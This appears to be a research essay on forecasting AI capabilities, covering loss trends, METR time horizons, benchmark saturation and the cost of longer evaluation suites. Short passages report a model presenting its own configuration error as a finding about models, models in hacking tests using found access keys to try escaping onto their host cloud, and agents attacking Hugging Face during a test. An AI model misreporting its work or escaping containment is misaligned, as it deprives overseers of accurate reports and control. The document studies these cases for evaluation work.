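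METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the later rate at four to ten times the earlier one.

The change of slope greatly affects forecasts. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities once the loss reaches 0.70 to 0.68. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. Although the old line had held for three years, anyone who extrapolated it in January 2026 would have been badly wrong by the summer.

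The speed-up may have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve shows a company catching up, and the curve could flatten again. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's barely moved. This fits gw's account, though it doesn't rule out that AI has begun to speed up research.

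### What loss leaves out

Loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Almost nobody would call the two models equally capable. Kaplan (2026) similarly notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased the capability of Anthropic's models but hardly changed their loss.

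Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a measure of loss misses. Using 19 open models that reason before answering, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a formula that predicts ECI from loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so loss alone would have missed about half of their progress. If five points still equal one doubling, a year's gain of 6.9 points multiplies the time horizon by about 2.6. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result carries over to the leading closed models, which may depend even more on later training.

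The number is also hard to compare between companies because models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token. Ivanov corrected for this, but Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in how its models divide text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI also tested its models on a rather small amount of text.

Even with a perfectly measured loss, a developer wouldn't know which abilities to expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI learned that 0.76 was enough for original mathematics only by training the model and giving it mathematics to do, and a developer would have to learn about a dangerous ability the same way.

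Loss and test scores have shown progress speeding up at different times. ECI accelerated in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In 2026 the loss began to fall steeply, but neither ECI nor METR's own capability index had a matching break. METR's tentative explanation, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long series of output tokens to work through a problem. Progress in the second skill can raise test scores while the loss stays the same. A developer that relied on loss would not have expected the 2024 acceleration in ECI, and one that relied on ECI would not yet see any change in capability that the 2026 fall in loss may bring.

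### Smooth on one scale and sudden on another

Well before these charts existed, researchers disputed whether AI progress was smooth. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small models lacked and larger ones had. On some arithmetic problems, models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply, so nobody could have predicted the larger models' scores by extrapolating from the smaller models.

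Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness often came from the scoring. If a model must get every digit of a sum right to earn any credit, steady improvement on each digit looks like a jump. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, scores rose smoothly.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument implies that a better measure could have given forecasters warning of the jump. The jump is still real, however. Someone attacking a power grid gets no partial credit, so safety depends on the chance of completing the whole attack. In the earlier example of a 100-step attack that a single mistake ends, this chance rises from under 1% to 91% as success on each step goes from 95.3% to 99.9%. Evaluators can predict this rise only if they have measured the steps, as AISI does when it counts how far a model gets through a simulated network. They also need to know how the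 steps combine and whether a model can recover from its mistakes.

### Testing for a change of pace

Even smooth progress can speed up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: ECI, METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML. Epoch fitted eight types of curve to the early part of each series, checked how well they predicted later models, then moved the cut-off forward by one model and repeated the process. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead, about as far as a developer would need to look to plan its next tests.

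Three of the four measures had accelerated. The curve that predicted best used one straight line for models that reason before answering and another for models that don't. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each measure, so the data don't determine the growth rate.

Progress on WeirdML had not accelerated. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and developers have trained their models heavily. A trend from those fields may be a poor guide to progress in biology, or on any task where success is difficult to check.

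Industry-wide averages can also hide what happens at a single company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer points out that the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up because of the same change in training that OpenAI had made earlier, not because AI was doing the research. That would be a different explanation for the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic.

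The timing matters more for forecasting than the cause. A developer that predicted its next model's capabilities from those of its past models would have been wrong once, just after its training method changed, which is when a safety test would have been most useful.

### A forecast that lasted a month

Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026 show how quickly a careful extrapolation can fail. On 14 January, when the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, she predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40. Her prediction was above the long-run trend because the faster recent trend might continue.

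After Opus 4.6 came out in February, Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that the longest horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year. She didn't take METR's 12-hour estimate literally, but she noted that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once.

Cotra's first forecast failed mainly because she had to choose between two growth rates, which give very different results after a few doublings. Starting from 12 hours, a horizon would reach about 35 hours after ten months if it doubled every 196 days, 60 hours if it doubled every 131 days, and 129 hours if it doubled every 89 days. METR has measured all three rates, over different periods.

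The starting point was just as uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, those bounds grow to 27 and 331 hours by December. ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time is robust to errors in human task times doesn't help much here, because a forecast also depends on the starting level, which the saturated suite could no longer measure.

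In January, Cotra put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%. After Opus 4.6, she still thought 10% was about right, but she no longer saw a solid trend that anyone could extrapolate to show it wouldn't happen soon.

### When test scores overstate useful ability

So far the errors have mostly made models look weaker than they were, but trends in test scores can also make them look much stronger. Hong, Burnham and Bye give three reasons in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026): test designers often measure new models against older ones rather than against people, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the tests. The first practice also makes suites run out of room. Scores on a test sized to past models can rise dramatically when the models have closed only a small part of the gap with human professionals.

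Some forecasters convert ECI scores into time horizons, which lets them extend METR's chart past the point where its tasks ran out. The largest claimed gap between such estimates and companies' own figures comes from the writer Ramez Naam (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model of September 2026, the converted horizon of 26.7 hours was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

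OpenAI's data, from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), give a less extreme picture. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how often agents completed research tasks without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's type of curve through the two points for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and about 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling time of about five months, which is within the range METR found on its own tasks. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to about 16 minutes, which agrees with Naam's observation that it grew slowly. The October figure is also close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. With only two points for each month, this is a rough calculation, but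 it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the choice of success rate.

The gap in level remains at the 50% horizon. METR put GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours even after counting every cheating run as a failure, about five times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. Some requests at work may be impossible for any agent, for example because they need information that only a colleague has. If a fifth of requests were impossible, the 80% horizon for October would be about 44 minutes instead of 16. Impossible requests could therefore explain a factor of nearly three, but not the full factor of 33. Part of the rest may come from the conversion, since the 26.7 hours is extrapolated beyond 16 hours, the limit up to which METR trusts its suite.

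Success also varied widely with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Epoch's trial on its own work supports the same conclusion. Hong and colleagues gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and a human colleague would have had to reject or revise every piece of work. Astra set a token limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the newer models Epoch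 tested met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index.

This test is also sized to current models, but in the opposite direction. Epoch dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If evaluators remove each task that models learn to do, the remaining tasks will always show that models can't yet do the job.

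These results are good evidence that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do every 12-hour office task. They are weaker evidence that a model is safe. An attacker can step in whenever an agent gets stuck, so the agent doesn't need to finish without help. Hacking also gives quick feedback, which makes it more like the benchmarks than like designing a good chart.

### How far a trend can be trusted

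A trend is most useful for deciding when to test again. Suppose a developer worries about models that can do month-long projects (about 160 hours of work), and its last reliable measurement was 16 hours. The gap is 3.3 doublings. Closing it would take 21 months at METR's slowest rate, 14 months at 131 days per doubling, and less than 10 months at the fastest rate. A careful developer would plan for the fastest rate and have longer tasks ready well before those 10 months are up.

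A trend can also support a weak test result, as it did for Greenblatt. If a model was trained by a familiar method with modestly more computing than its predecessors, and evaluators could measure those predecessors, a large hidden jump is unlikely. The argument is much weaker after a change in training, because the trend can't show whether the model still follows it. Developers know when they have made such a change, so they could report it in the system card, along with the score they predicted before testing.

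A trend also cannot replace measurements for long. If progress doubled in speed tomorrow, a chart that stopped in May 2026 would not show it. After six months without a measurement, evaluators would have to guess at growth by a factor of 2.6 if the doubling time is 131 days, or more than 4 if it is 89 days. The faster models improve, the more often evaluators need a test that the newest model can still fail.

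## Building tests that stronger models will not exhaust

Suppose an evaluator wants 50 new tasks that each take an expert 32 hours, with two people attempting every task so that the human baseline doesn't depend on one person's speed. The attempts alone take 3,200 hours of specialist time, which costs just over a million dollars at about $315 an hour. The evaluator must also pay people to design the tasks and write the graders.

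The true cost is probably higher because some attempts are unusable. If half failed or broke the rules, an evaluator who needed 100 usable attempts would have to pay for 200, or up to 6,400 hours of work. Half is plausible for 32-hour tasks, since people fail more often as tasks get longer.

### When a suite arrives too late

More money doesn't fully solve the problem, because building a suite also takes time. Suppose the best model has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours when the work begins, horizons double every four months, and the suite takes eight months to build. Assume the suite stays useful until a model's horizon equals the length of its longest tasks. This assumption is generous, because METR's last suite became unreliable when horizons reached about half the length of its longest tasks.

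| Longest tasks | Expert hours for two attempts at 50 such tasks | Time until the best model catches up | Useful life once finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 3,200 | 4 months | None (outgrown 4 months before completion) |
| 64 hours | 6,400 | 8 months | None (outgrown on completion) |
| 128 hours | 12,800 | 12 months | 4 months |
| 256 hours | 25,600 | 16 months | 8 months |

Each doubling of task length adds four months of useful life and doubles the cost of the baselines, which reaches about $8 million in the last row. Building the suite in four months instead of eight would also add four months, without making the tasks longer. But hiring more people can speed up the work only to a point, because one attempt at a 256-hour task takes more than six working weeks, and the evaluator may learn only at the end that the instructions were unclear.

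*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an April 2026 blog post, asked why METR hadn't added more long tasks, since it had the money. METR staff replied that the baselines for its existing suite had taken several researcher-years and were still incomplete. They expected making and timing tasks to become exponentially harder. They also expected the measure to become less valid, partly because most work that takes people 16 hours or more isn't fully self-contained.

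METR and Epoch AI made MirrorCode, a suite in which a model has to rebuild existing software. Models seem to have partly saturated it while it was still in development. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch believed would take a human engineer weeks. The tasks were also less representative of METR's existing suite than METR had wanted, so METR couldn't simply use them to extend that suite.

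Test makers may also have too little reason to pay for hard tasks. In Esposito and Zhang's economic model, a good test benefits everyone who relies on it, but its maker captures only part of that benefit. If a set of harder tasks costs $1 million and is worth $3 million to the public, a maker that captures 20% of the value gets back $600,000 and won't build it. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend sustained public funding and pools of secret tasks, with maintainers who keep replacing the tasks and publish their procedures.

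The argument about funding is plausible, but its model assumes without proof that harder tasks cost ever more to write. The evidence on expert pay comes from micro1, a vendor that gains if people believe experts are scarce. Keeping tasks secret prevents leaks, but the test can still become too easy as AI models grow more capable.

### METR's longer suite

In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* warned that METR might struggle to create similar software tasks that could measure agents' true horizons, but METR did extend its measurements. Kinniment and colleagues published the new results on 20 November, almost ten months after the previous version of the suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added some tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones and others that were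 more open-ended.

Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes these figures from the news site The Information. This doubling rate means tenfold growth a year, compared with 6.9-fold on the previous suite.

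A working week is about 40 hours, so if METR measured that horizon rather than extrapolating it, the new limit must be well above the old one of 16 hours. The old suite needed 30-hour tasks to measure a 16-hour horizon. By the same ratio, a 40-hour horizon requires tasks of about 75 hours. Even if the longest new tasks took a month of work, or 160 hours, the reliable limit would be about 85 hours. At the reported rate, models would reach that limit about four months after the update.

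METR could add long tasks faster by timing fewer people. Faisal reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. The METR staff who replied to the April post described a way to produce many such estimates by calibrating AI judges of difficulty. A judge estimates the length of tasks that people have already completed. Evaluators compare its estimates with the real times, correct any consistent error, and then use the judge on tasks that nobody has timed.

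The correction is only as reliable as the timed tasks it is based on. METR had timed people on only five of the longest tasks in the previous suite. A judge that is accurate on two-hour tasks could still be wrong by a factor of two on week-long ones, and there would be few human times to check it against.

Random errors in the estimates partly cancel across many tasks, but a shared bias doesn't. If the bias were as large as the typical difference between people, which ErnestScribbler calculated as a factor of 2.3, a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The recent doubling time is also uncertain, because growth from 16 to 40 hours is only 1.3 doublings.

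Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. The plots help readers judge whether tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI. If models did as well on 80-hour tasks as on 40-hour ones, adding the longer tasks would not have helped the suite measure stronger models.

### Tasks that require judgement

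METR also added tasks whose success a program can't check. In one, models designed AI evaluations that METR might use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

A test on which every model scores zero has headroom, but it doesn't show which models are better. METR's staff got more information by also grading the designs on a scale. A year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar", while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". The bar is apparently lower than what METR needs for its own work, since METR still found none of the designs useful.

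Judgement tasks should stay useful for longer than automatically graded ones, because developers can't easily train models on work that no program can score. But they are expensive, since skilled people have to read every answer. METR has too few of them to establish a trend. Matt Putz of METR called such tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed.

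The graders' ability is another limit. METR's staff can recognise an evaluation about as good as their own, but they might reject a better one because they don't see why it works. They could reduce this problem by running the most promising designs and checking whether the results are informative, though each answer would then take longer to grade.

### Scores without a maximum

An evaluator can avoid a fixed ceiling by measuring how good a result is instead of whether it passes. METR does this with the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, its constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model faster.

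One such task can also replace many pass-or-fail tasks when time is short. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and used five tasks, including the speedrun and a set of rated conceptual arguments. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on the speedrun and information from Anthropic to judge the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

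But a result from so few tasks is fragile. A model may be unusually good at this one problem, as Opus 4.6 seemed to be on a handful of METR's research tasks. The competition is also popular and public, so a model could have learned the best published tricks in training. An evaluator can check for this by changing the problem enough that those tricks no longer work and seeing whether the model keeps its lead.

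An open-ended score also doesn't show by itself how dangerous a model is, which is why Anthropic's kernel task still needed a pass mark. Many open-ended scores have a natural limit. A program's running time can't fall below zero, for example, and each improvement usually leaves less to gain. Two models near that limit would be as hard to tell apart as two that passed 99% of a suite.

### Problems nobody has solved

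Tests built from unsolved problems don't cap a model's score at what human experts have already achieved. The evaluator picks a problem whose solution people or software can check, and sees whether the model solves it. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath includes a set of open problems, and the First Proof project collects open problems from mathematicians and gives them to AI systems. Mythos Preview produced a result of this kind in cryptography when it found an attack on HAWK.

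Each problem is useful only once, because after someone publishes the solution, later models may have seen it in training, and their success is weak evidence of ability. Evaluators can still compare models by giving them all a new batch at the same time. For example, if First Proof released ten problems in June, three models could attempt them that month on equal terms.

To compare models across batches, evaluators could run the same older model on each new batch. If it solves two of ten problems in June and four of ten in December, the second batch is probably easier, and evaluators can allow for that when they score newer models. With only ten problems, though, the difference between two and four could easily be due to chance.

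Failure on unsolved problems is poor evidence of safety, because nobody knows how hard they are. A model that can't find a new attack on a cipher may still be able to break into a hospital's network with known methods. The unpublished research problem that METR gave Mythos Preview is a useful compromise. The researchers who wrote it knew the solution, so METR could give partial credit for each insight, but the model couldn't have read the solution beforehand.

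### Networks that resemble real ones

Hacking tests can measure stronger models if they replace single puzzles with whole systems to attack. According to Axios, Irregular released a benchmark in late June 2026 that measures whether a model can run its own commands on another machine, gain more rights than its account should have, and reach a restricted network. These are steps in a real intrusion, so success at them is more closely related to harm than finding a hidden string is.

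David Slater of Armadin told Axios that his company's agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells automated attack testing, so it benefits from the view that public benchmarks are "totally saturated". Its agents also had extra training and help from human experts, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary model can do alone. But it suggests that a motivated team may exhaust a public test within weeks.

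Models can exhaust realistic networks too. AISI found that the two Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Evaluators can keep such a range useful for longer by adding defenders, adding steps, or measuring the cost of each success. These changes also make the test more relevant to real attacks, which can fail because someone notices them.

Making a test more realistic also makes it less safe, because a realistic test needs working accounts, keys and connections, and each gives a model another possible way out. Slater described models that found access keys and used them to try to escape onto the cloud system running them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so evaluators can't treat this risk as remote. Stricter isolation reduces the danger, but it can also remove the features that made the test realistic.

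### Work that somebody paid for

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives agents real freelance projects that professionals have already been paid to complete, and counts how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. Reusing the professionals' work avoids some of the cost of human baselines.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the index still clearly separates the leading models. But under the item-response formula, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is 3.3 units of ability, and another rise of that size would bring the score to 95%. If progress continued at the same pace, the index would have little room left to measure further gains by the end of 2027.

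People have to judge each result, so the index is slower and more expensive to run than an automatically graded test. Its top mark is also still set by the work of one professional. Because freelance projects are ordinary commercial work, a high score is better evidence that a model could replace workers than that it could help with an attack.

### Controlled trials with people

Safety policies often depend on how much a model would help someone, which a trial can measure directly. The evaluator randomly assigns people to different tools and compares what they achieve. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6.

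The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Comparing two AI models is more practical than comparing AI with no AI, because nobody has to give up tools they normally use. It also lets evaluators measure each new model against the last one, even when both are much better than an unaided person.

A speed-up of 1.8 times doesn't mean the results were 1.8 times as good. If most of the easy improvements came in the first few hours, the Fable 5 group might have gained little from the rest of the day. The measure also counts only the time people spent actively working. A model that ran experiments overnight while its user slept would seem to save a lot of time, even if it used far more computing.

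METR called the study a pilot, and it covered only one task. A developer worried about biological weapons would need a different trial, with novices and laboratory work. A study of AI help in that field by the group AIxBio took months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, then by the end of a six-month trial, newer models can do tasks about three times as long as the tested model can. Trials are therefore better for checking what a test score means in practice than for deciding whether to release the newest model.

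Measurements of AI's effect on productivity may outlast time horizons as a measure of progress. In a reply to the April post, METR staff suggested that METR might be able to tell in 2027 whether AI makes people ten times as productive, but not whether a model's time horizon exceeds 200 hours.

### What to report with a score

Better reporting takes almost no extra work and shows when a test lacks headroom, though it can't create any. An average score doesn't show which tasks a model passed. Two models might each pass 90 of 100 tasks, one failing the ten hardest and the other failing ten easy ones because of careless mistakes. Evaluators should therefore publish the hardest level a model has passed. AISI does this when it reports how many steps of a simulated attack a model completed and whether it reached the end.

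Evaluators should label a model's score as a lower bound if the model passes nearly every task. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR wrote that it could not find an upper bound with these tasks. METR still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it cited other evidence for that view, such as the model's poor choices on an open-ended research task.

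Evaluators can also decide in advance when to retire a test. For example, they might stop using a suite for rule-outs once any model passes 90% of it, because each task then provides only about a third as much information as one that the model passes half the time. Setting the rule beforehand prevents a developer from keeping a test only as long as it gives convenient results. Epoch AI applies a similar rule to decide whether a model has enough informative scores to enter its index. By contrast, METR published its 16-hour limit on the same day as the result that made it necessary.

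The retirement rule should include an earlier trigger for starting work on a replacement. If a new suite takes eight months to build and horizons double every four months, work has to begin when the best model's horizon reaches a quarter of the current suite's limit. For METR's 16-hour limit, that is four hours, which Claude Opus 4.5 had passed by December 2025.

Finally, evaluators should show results at several budgets. AISI already does this for its hacking horizons, and Irregular proposes it for the cost per success. If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget, readers can see that the model could probably do more with a larger one, even if the score is low.
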